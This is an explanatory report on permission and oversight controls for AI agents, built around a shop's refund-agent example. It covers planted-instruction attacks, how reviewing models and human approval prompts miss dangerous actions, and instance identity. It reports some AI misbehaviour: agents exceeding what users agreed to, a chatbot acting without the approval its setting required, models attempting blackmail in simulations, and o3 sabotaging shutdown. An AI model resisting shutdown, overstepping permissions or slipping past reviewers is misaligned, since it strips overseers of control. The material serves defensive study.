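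Most of the bad drafts were accepted because the certificate lacked detail. In 24 of the 40, the agent created an entry with too large an amount and the certificate had no adequate limit. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records and limits in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang calculated that a stricter check would have rejected all 40 bad drafts, but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

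### Hiding tools until they are needed

An operator can also keep a dangerous tool off the agent's tool list until the conditions for using it are met. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* describes a system that shows the agent a risky tool only if the task needs it and a trusted step has set the right marker, such as "payment confirmed". Until then the agent can't call the tool, even if it is following a planted instruction.

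To decide which tools the task needs, the system compares possible sequences of steps and chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps

A low-risk step has a risk score of 0, a medium-risk step 1 and a high-risk step 4. The operator sets λ to control how many extra steps it will accept to avoid a risky tool. Avoiding one high-risk step is worth five extra steps once λ exceeds 5 / 4 = 1.25.

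The researchers built a test with 100 tools, 26 of them risky, and 182 tasks. They attacked 80 of the tasks with three planted messages each. The simulated agent followed every planted instruction if it could see the tool. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible, 25% succeeded when only the tools for the next step were visible, and none succeeded with the additional markers. The agent completed every legitimate task in all three cases. Seven commercial and open models repeated the last two results exactly, but had to process about 17% more text. When λ was too low, the system chose dangerous shortcuts that it then refused to open, and the completion rate fell to 89%.

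These clean numbers come from a test that the researchers wrote themselves. The 25% is the share of attacked tasks in which they included a dangerous shortcut. Some of their markers are also easy to obtain. Reading an email can set the marker that confirms a recipient, and reading a file sets the one that approves deleting it. Once the marker is set, the system makes the tool available without checking the arguments, so an agent could send a message to the wrong person. If an attacker can forge the marker, the success rate returns to 25%.

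Zhu and Wang's tests with real models suggest that a system needs to check the arguments passed to tools as well as hide unneeded tools. When they hid the tools that a request did not need, unsafe proposals fell from 50% to 44%, from 89% to 59%, and from 93% to 70%. Many of the remaining unsafe proposals used a permitted tool to do too much. The shop can hide the refund tool while its agent answers a question about delivery times, but the agent needs that tool when someone asks for a refund, even if that person is a thief.

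### When rules conflict

All of these designs need an answer when two rules match the same call. Suppose three departments at the shop have each written a sensible rule:

- Finance: ask a person about any refund over £50.
- Security: refuse any refund from an account with a suspected takeover.
- Customer service: immediately refund any order over £1,000 if the buyer has been a customer for five years and the warehouse has received the goods.

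The customer asking for £4,000 has bought from the shop for six years, and the goods are back in the warehouse. The account is also under suspicion, so all three rules apply.

The usual names for ways of settling conflicts between rules come from OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), an industry standard for writing access rules. Under deny-overrides, one refusal defeats any number of permissions, and permit-overrides does the reverse. Under first-applicable, the software reads the rules in order and follows the first that matches. The United Nations telecommunications agency's edition of the standard (ITU, 2013) lists all three. It doesn't list most-specific-wins, a principle familiar from law and internet routing, under which the rule with the narrowest conditions prevails.

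XACML's rules permit or deny, so the shop has to decide where "ask" fits. The natural choice is to treat it as stricter than permit and looser than deny.

| Method | Rule that prevails | What happens to the £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Security | The shop refuses the refund |
| Permit-overrides | Customer service | The shop pays at once |
| First-applicable, in the order above | Finance | A person decides |
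| Most-specific-wins, counting conditions | Customer service | The shop pays at once |

The facts and the rules are the same in every row, but under two of the methods the shop may be paying a thief without anyone checking.

First-applicable is easy to follow but depends on the order of the list. Any of the three rules could come first, so an employee who reorders the rules while tidying the file could change who gets paid. Most-specific-wins avoids this, but the shop must agree on what "specific" means. The customer service rule has the most conditions, but the security rule, which has only one, may apply to a single account out of thousands, so someone could reasonably call it the narrowest.

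Deny-overrides is the safest choice for payments because the order of the rules doesn't matter and a forgotten permission elsewhere in the system can't cancel a security rule. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, treats explicit denials the same way. The drawback is that exceptions don't work unless someone edits the rule that denies the request. If the shop adds a rule allowing refunds to customers who have proved their identity, that rule will have no effect until someone adds "unless the customer has proved their identity" to the security rule.

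Permit-overrides makes sense where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful permission. The shop might use it for freezing accounts, since staff can lift a mistaken freeze in a minute but can't recover stolen money.

The software also has to handle missing facts. A draft successor to XACML from OASIS has four possible results: permit, deny, indeterminate and not applicable. "Not applicable" means that no rule matched, while "indeterminate" means that the software couldn't evaluate one. Suppose the shop's fraud database is down, so the software can't evaluate the security rule. If it treats that rule as not applicable, the finance rule prevails under deny-overrides and the £4,000 refund goes to a human reviewer, who may approve it without knowing that fraud is suspected. A thief whose request would normally be refused could therefore wait for an outage and might get paid.

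The names of the methods can also mislead. Despite its cautious name, deny-unless-permit, one of the methods in the ITU's list, permits a request if any rule permits it, even if other rules deny it, so it would allow the £4,000 payment. The list also includes only-one-applicable, which reports an error if more than one policy applies. That error would at least have alerted the shop that its departments disagree, but OASIS removes the method in the draft of XACML 4.0. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that defining XACML in ordinary English also invites misreading, and they rewrite its definitions in formal logic.

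Real systems often mix methods. Within one policy, Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, which is deny-overrides. It also lets an organisation stack several policies in order of priority. Across these policies it uses first-applicable, so if the top policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, the software stops without checking the lower ones. Shi, He and colleagues say that lower policies can add further restrictions, but under the procedure they publish, this is true only of calls that the top policy doesn't mention. A lower policy can also allow such a call, so the procedure doesn't guarantee their claim that the combined policies never allow more than the top one does alone.

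Progent guarantees that no lower policy can undo an explicit prohibition in the top policy. If the shop used Progent, it should therefore put the security rule in the top policy. If customer service had the top policy, the software would follow its permission and release the £4,000 before reaching the security rule.

### Ranking instructions inside the model

Vendors train models to rank instructions by source, with the vendor's rules first, then the operator's, then the user's. Models are supposed to treat text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page, only as information. If the shop tells its agent never to discuss other people's orders and a customer asks about a neighbour's, the model should follow the shop. Shi, He and colleagues cite early work from 2024 in which Wallace and colleagues trained models to prioritise privileged instructions.

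The ranking is useful because it applies to behavior that a check on tool calls doesn't cover, such as what the agent tells a customer. Models vary greatly in how well they follow it. Uchibeke's game gives a rough idea of how well they do so when a user pushes against the operator's wishes. On the first level, the model refused to request a transfer in only 202 of 788 attempts, about 26%. The players were trying hard to mislead the model, which Uchibeke describes only as a frontier model.

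Some models resist planted text better than others. In Shi, He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o, 6.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% with a Meta model trained to resist them. Adding Progent reduced the rate to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% for the Meta model. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

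Even a 4.8% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A message that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures. The same arithmetic applies to Progent, because a model writes its policies. With GPT-4o, 1.0% of attacks got past Progent, which gives an 18% chance over twenty attempts. Only a fixed rule, such as a refund limit that no model can change, keeps the chance at zero for every attempt.

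Ranking instructions is also different from deciding who has authority. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use. Ranking the operator above the user resolves the first case but not the second, as when a junior employee asks for the finance director's appointments. An action needs authority from both the operator and the user, and an outside check can require both.

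The ranking also would not settle the shop's dispute over the £4,000. Finance, security and customer service all speak for the operator, so their three rules have the same rank. The model would have to use its own judgement to choose between them, after reading a message from someone who may be a thief.

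## Human approval and automated review

When a rule returns "ask", the enforcement point holds the tool call until a person or a second language model reviews it. By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered model reviewers in their coding agents. Anthropic has since made one the default, arguing that people approve nearly everything.

### What an approval covers

If the support agent's request for a £4,000 refund reaches a member of the shop's staff, how well that person can judge it depends on what the screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compares four screen designs. The first leaves out the arguments of the tool call, and the second includes them (here, the order number and the amount). The third adds the policy and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contains the same facts as the log but groups them by what the steps add up to. The fraud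 warning might be thirty lines above the amount in the log, while the grouped version could put them side by side.

Shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to control a computer, are harder to judge because the text may not reveal the effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build output and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, whose build file is written differently, it deletes the source code and its history.

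The shop also has to decide what each approval covers. The narrowest approval covers one call with specific arguments, so the agent must ask again if it changes the amount or the destination. Many systems also offer broader choices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes menus of "Always", "Once" and "Never" that designers copied from mobile phones. Choosing "Always" saves time, but the permission can remain after the reason for it has gone. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.

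The facts can also change between the approval and the action. A staff member might approve the refund at 10:00, and the security agent might flag the account at 10:10, before the payment goes out at 10:15. To prevent this, the software should run every rule again just before the call and treat the approval as only one of the facts. The security rule would then stop the payment. Giving approvals an expiry time also helps, because a week-old approval is weak evidence about the account's current state.

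### Whether people read the requests

Approval fatigue means people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The problem is older than AI agents. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on permission prompts in which overwhelmed users often granted more access than they should have.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so neither figure proves that people weren't reading the prompts.

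Anthropic's August post also describes a more direct test of attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a practice environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

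Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. They had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and its post doesn't say how often the testers rejected harmless commands. The result may not apply to a shop employee who reads "refund £4,000", which is much easier to understand than a shell command.

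*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points to unclear prompts as well as frequent ones. Its researchers examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, some to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. Some reports fell into both groups.

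People also turn approval prompts off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, from late 2025 to early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but it works badly for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

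The same study suggests that an operator could ask for approval far less often by asking only about irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and a shop's agents might send emails and payments much more often.

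### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a reviewing model. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Auto mode first allows edits to files inside the current project and tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. Other actions go to the reviewing model unless one of the user's narrow rules already allows them. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

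The review has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published the following error rates in March:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
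| Real cases where the agent overstepped | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the wrongful blocks, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure matters most because it comes from real behaviour, but it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

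In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

Vague instructions make this weakness much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from 2026, used 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the action's target, extent or risk uncertain. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions never reached the reviewing model. BestHub's summary of the research, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that auto mode allows without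 review. The researchers chose ambiguous prompts on purpose, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, but people do give vague instructions.

Anthropic's newer results are better. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the reviewing model with synthetic cases. After Anthropic gave the model more information about the code it was protecting, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

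Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm.

How much a reviewer adds depends on the agent it reviews. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them without a reviewer. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

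A model is fast and doesn't tire, so it suits reviewing the routine requests that people stop reading. But if an attacker finds wording that gets past it, the same wording may work repeatedly. A person can use knowledge that isn't in the transcript, such as what the customer said on the phone, and can take responsibility for the decision. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

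The shop has another reason to be careful with a reviewer like auto mode's, which relies heavily on whether the user authorised the action. The shop's user is a customer who may be a thief, so its reviewer would have to judge the request against the shop's own rules and fraud records instead. Michael and Roesner likewise warn that a customer's wishes must not determine what a customer-service agent may do.

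### How many harmful actions get through

The number of harmful actions that run is

harmful actions that run = N × h × m

where N is the number of actions, h the share that are harmful and m the reviewer's miss rate. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month and one in 1,000 is harmful, a proportion chosen only for the example. The reviewer then faces 100 harmful actions.

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | Harmful actions that run each month |
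|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's August experiment | 11% | 11 |
| Auto mode, real oversteps in March | 17% | 17 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous instructions | 81% | 81 |
| Paid testers, Anthropic's August experiment | 86.4% | 86 |

Only the two August rows use the same commands, so only they can be compared directly. Even in the best row, 11 harmful actions a month remain, and at ten times the volume there would be 110. That may be tolerable if each one spoils a scratch file, but not if the harm is a £4,000 payment to a thief.

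At Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate, the reviewer would also wrongly block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions. With a 17% miss rate, it would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. Staff who investigated every block would soon get used to finding nothing wrong.

In the August experiment, having a person approve every command added almost nothing to automated review. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode had allowed. If either could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the company's agents matched Anthropic's sample and staff were asked only about the irreversible 0.8% of actions, they would get about 800 requests a month, or 27 a day. They could read that many properly, though the experiment doesn't show how much better they would do.

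### What products let users control

In a July 2026 study, Michael and Roesner examined how much say users have over an agent's permissions. They began with well-known research on agent security and followed its citations between April and early June. They found 30 candidates and kept 21 that proposed a concrete way for users to set permissions. Eight were peer-reviewed papers, 12 were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper. For each, they recorded how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into a policy, and how it enforces the policy.

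Twelve of the systems try to reduce the user's work, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Eleven express policies in a formal language that software can check. Twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement, either through fixed code or by asking the user. No system fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious gap because users make mistakes and their needs change.

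Michael and Roesner then tried five products from two companies: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set permissions, gave the agents tasks and watched what happened. The products tended to offer either constant prompts or a reviewing model that users could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode works in a remote browser that had no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer that users could switch off, but only for all tools at once.

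The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when its setting was "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and according to the browser's technical log, the software had marked the call as not needing approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. Michael and Roesner could not see inside the product, so they inferred from its behaviour that a model had made the decision.

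The study covers only two vendors at one point in time, and the products have changed since. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, which means that a model will review actions for more users, instead of prompts asking them for approval. Security specialists want finer control than either option gives. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the more than 20 experts and officials consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. One contributor's company sells tools for overseeing agents.

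### Approving a plan in advance

A person could approve a whole plan once instead of twenty separate steps. People seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they spotted a danger, but even then they must have some idea of what the plan contains.

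A plan limits the agent only if the enforcement point blocks actions outside it. A plan such as "Resolve the customer's complaint" would permit almost anything. A bounded plan for the shop would name the order, the maximum refund and the original card, and would expire at the end of the day. The agent could then check the order, issue the refund and write to the customer without further approval, but would need a new approval to refund a different card.

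Software that learns from past approvals could quietly weaken human approval as a safeguard. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with the user. When a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the agent skipped approval for low-risk plans, although signals such as security-sensitive files still triggered a check. Real Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. From approvals alone, software can't tell whether a person read the request and agreed or clicked without reading.

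### Summaries with detail on demand

Giving reviewers a summary that links to the full record is a reasonable compromise between too little information, which forces them to guess, and so much that they may read none of it. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write the summary, because a thief may have misled the agent. The software should take the amount, the recipient and any warnings directly from the tool call and the shop's records.

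Wu and colleagues built software, Caper, that produces such a summary for shell commands. It records what a command does and reduces the record from a median of 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9. The summary lists changed files, attempts to use the network and any reading of passwords. When the researchers removed the lines of the summary that showed how each file's contents had changed, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Caper's reviewer is a model, so the test doesn't show how much detail a human reviewer needs.

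### Provisional actions

Caper gets its summary by running the command before review. It saves a copy of the agent's closed workspace, runs the command in the original with the network off, and shows the effects to the reviewing model. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason. Because the command runs only once, the approved result can't differ from the one the model reviewed.

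Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 71.6% of tasks without approval, in 35.3% to 94.1% across six existing systems, and in 7.8% with Caper. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that saw only the conversation wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins, while Caper blocked 1.0%.

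On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the rate of harm from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best existing system, auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the 14.8% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. With Caper, the agent also safely completed fewer of these tasks, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval, because it declined or paused more often.

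The timing of the review matters as much as the evidence. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent what changed after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. Of the 36 dangerous runs in which the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

Rolling back a workspace can't retrieve anything that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network. They warn that a malicious tool might detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions until later. They did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it in this way.

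The shop can't take back a £4,000 refund once it is paid, so it can have the agent enter the refund as pending in the shop's own system. The refund stays pending until a person has checked the customer's identity and the software has run the rules again. The agent's work can be undone until the payment is made. This works only if the agent has no key that lets it pay directly.

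## What counts as one system

Suppose the shop suspends its support agent after a suspicious refund request. The suspension could cover one conversation, all of the agent's conversations, the software the shop wrote, or the model behind it, which thousands of other businesses may also use. The shop has to decide which of these it means before it can enforce the suspension.

### Six possible units

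| Unit | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained network, as a product that its maker may update | The language model that the support agent calls |
| Version | The model with one particular set of weights, the numbers that training produces | The release that the vendor is running this week |
| Agent software | The program around the model, with its instructions and tools | The support agent's prompt, refund function and limits |
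| Instance | One running copy, with its own session and memory | The conversation with the customer who wants £4,000 |
| Group | Several instances working together on a task | The support agent and the sub-agents it starts to search old orders |
| Operator's account | The account that all of these run on | The shop's account with the vendor |

The units differ in how long they last and how many copies exist. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a model's identity as stable until someone retrains the model. A weight hash, a short code computed from the weights, can identify the version. But two businesses running the same weights have the same hash, even if their agents behave differently. A single agent configuration may also run as thousands of processes at once, some of them very brief.

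The computer that runs the model is a poor unit for identifying which system acted. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that one machine can process many conversations at once, and that a single conversation can move from New York to Texas to California between replies. Switching off a machine could therefore interrupt unrelated conversations without stopping the agent that caused the problem.

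Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these things, if any, would be a mind, and allow that no single answer may be correct. *The Artificial Self* also argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around the instance, the model or the persona. An operator doesn't have to settle this, because it can record several units for each tool call and use whichever it needs.

### Different units for different purposes

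To repair a fault, the shop needs to know the model version and the agent software. If new weights cause the agent to misread currencies, other operators using that version may have the same problem, and the vendor has to fix it. If the shop's own refund function drops a decimal point, changing the model won't help.

When the shop revokes access, it should choose the smallest unit that contains the problem. If a customer's message has misled one instance, ending that instance may be enough, whereas closing the shop's account would stop all three agents. The outside service must also be able to tell that unit apart from the others, which it can't do while the agents share a key.

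A victim who wants compensation needs a person or company that can pay it. A model version has no assets, and the customer who lost £4,000 has little reason to care which instance sent the payment. The operator's account identifies the shop, which can then try to recover its loss from the vendor if the model was at fault.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how existing rules for identifying software blur the difference between a program and one running copy of it.

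### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history.

An ID would hold an identifier and attributes, which are any information that might help someone deal with the instance. The identifier would have two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes to start with: a document describing the system and its tests, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of any instances that this instance came from or created.

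The company that runs the system for users, usually the vendor, would issue the ID. The vendor can see when a user opens a new session. The agent would then send the ID with its requests to outside services. Banks, for example, could ask for it before accepting large transactions. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which services would still admit agents without IDs but might limit how many requests those agents can make.

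Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents through several vendors to make the calls, and the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

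They also concede several ways in which the scheme could fail:

- A vendor can't detect every new instance. A user could combine instances from two vendors in software of their own, and neither vendor would know that the combination existed.
- A user could paste an old conversation into a new session, which would break the link between the two.
- People who run models on their own computers have no vendor to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like the one that issues free security certificates to websites, but leave the details to later work.
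- The attributes may be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.
- Someone could lend an ID, or attach a stolen one to another agent. An innocent user might then get the blame, so investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive.

There are also privacy objections. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

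The first three weaknesses matter most for catching criminals, who have strong reasons to exploit them. The scheme is more promising for operators who want their agents to be identifiable, and for services that can refuse agents that have no ID.

### Thin and thick identity

A scheme like this can help lead investigators to a person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will also need to tell the agents apart. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running the one that approved the connection.

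Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean tying an action to a human principal, much as banks check who their customers are. "Thick identity" means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each have stable, coherent goals, then attributing actions to those units. A thick unit needn't match any row in the table above. It could be one instance, or a hundred instances of different models that pursue the same goal.

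Their case for thick identity has four premises:

1. Holding people liable will not prevent many of the harms that agents cause.
2. Agents have goals of their own and make decisions that no person made.
3. Agents change their behaviour when costs and rewards change.
4. A penalty works only if it affects the goals of the agent that did the harm.

They conclude that the law must be able to penalise agents directly, and must therefore be able to tell them apart.

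### Testing the premises

Arbel and colleagues support the first premise by comparing operators with employers. If a Walmart employee murders people, punishing only Walmart would make little sense, because the company often couldn't have predicted or prevented the murders. An operator likewise can't check every decision its agent makes without losing the benefit of having an agent. Some operators will also be abroad, bankrupt or dead.

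Despite these gaps, an operator has far more control over an agent than Walmart has over an employee. The shop can remove the refund tool, cap the amount or hold every payment for review. Arbel and colleagues say that liability doesn't deter anyone when prevention would have been impracticable. But the operator still chose to use the agent, and if it has to pay even for unforeseeable harm, it may use agents less or only for safer work. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, see the allocation of rights and duties among people as the central question.

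The second premise is partly right. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which models attempted blackmail without being asked. This shows that models can do things no one intended, but thick identity also requires goals stable enough to define a lasting unit. An agent that follows a planted instruction may pursue a stranger's aim for ten minutes and then return to its task. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which prompts radically changed how models behaved. Arbel and colleagues themselves list the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour as one reason agents are hard to identify.

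As evidence for the third premise, Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already try another method when one fails or takes too long. They also built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models respond. They argue that software doesn't need desires or fears for a penalty to affect it, because only behaviour matters, and note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins. This answers the objection that software has no feelings, but a model's response to a penalty described in its prompt is weak evidence of how it would respond to a fine that a court might impose next year. Such a fine could influence a sub-agent that exists for twenty seconds only if the sub-agent were pursuing something that outlasts it.

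The fourth premise is the strongest. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are content as long as either one succeeds, the law has to punish both. Either case could apply to copies of an agent.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for AI systems. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. o3, but no other model tested, resisted less when the prompt described shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt said that no other copy existed. However, the models may have been responding to the wording in some other way.

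### The algorithmic corporation

Even if all four premises hold, no one knows how to read an agent's goals reliably. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is meant to make reading those goals unnecessary. People would own the A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An A-corp's acts, such as making a contract or spending money, would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents. For example, the manager might allow one agent only to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its permission against a public register. The A-corp could not later claim that an agent with valid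 permission had exceeded its role.

The register would provide thin identity because owners would have to disclose who they are. Like shareholders, they would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had ordered the wrongdoing or left the A-corp without adequate funds.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the manager has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will spend the A-corp's resources on something else, and the A-corp may fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act as coherent agents that avoid breaking the law because fines would take away resources they need.

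They respond to two further objections:

- An agent might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it acquire them. They reply that the law could see and seize those resources, that lawful ways to prosper make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the system they profit from. This works only while the agent still depends on resources that the law can reach.
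- AI-run companies could come to control much of the economy. They reply that the gains from AI might otherwise go to a few technology companies, that governments could tax A-corps, and that people would still have the vote.

Other problems are harder to answer. An A-corp with £1,000 can't lose more than £1,000, so a fine gives it little reason to avoid causing £1 million of harm. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms and criminals who switch identities among the challenges, but don't reply directly to either.

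The agents' incentives also depend on the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all the A-corp's money, which would leave its agents with nothing to protect. They suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals, but the shop may not want its refund agent to do that.

A certificate also doesn't prove which agent acted, since a thief with the master key could produce a valid one. And an agent that damages a stranger's property may never present a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would fail in such cases, and would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public. They would also require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes automatic systems that detect penalised agents trying to return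 under a new identity.

The thin half of the proposal, a register that links agents to their owners, doesn't depend on the thick half. It would be useful even if no agent ever responded to a fine. The register may not need a new kind of company either, because the shop can already own property and be sued. If the refund agent ran as a separate A-corp with little money, a wronged customer might recover less than by suing the shop.

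### An update halfway through a task

Suppose the support agent checks the £4,000 request on Monday, the vendor replaces the model overnight, and the agent sends the refund on Tuesday. Chan and colleagues would change the part of the ID that names the system. They don't say whether an instance that is already running should keep the part that names the instance.

The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin would count two successive candidates for a mind in this case. They argue that a model passes internal information from word to word, and that the transcript doesn't preserve it. David Chalmers, whose view they discuss, counts one continuing "thread" because the new model takes over the conversation.

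For the shop, the answer depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know that the version changed. The customer is still dealing with the same shop and should have the same claim against it. For permissions, *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses an account on which an AI system remains the same only if it is as trustworthy as before in the same situations. The shop could apply this idea by testing the new version before letting it continue to issue refunds.

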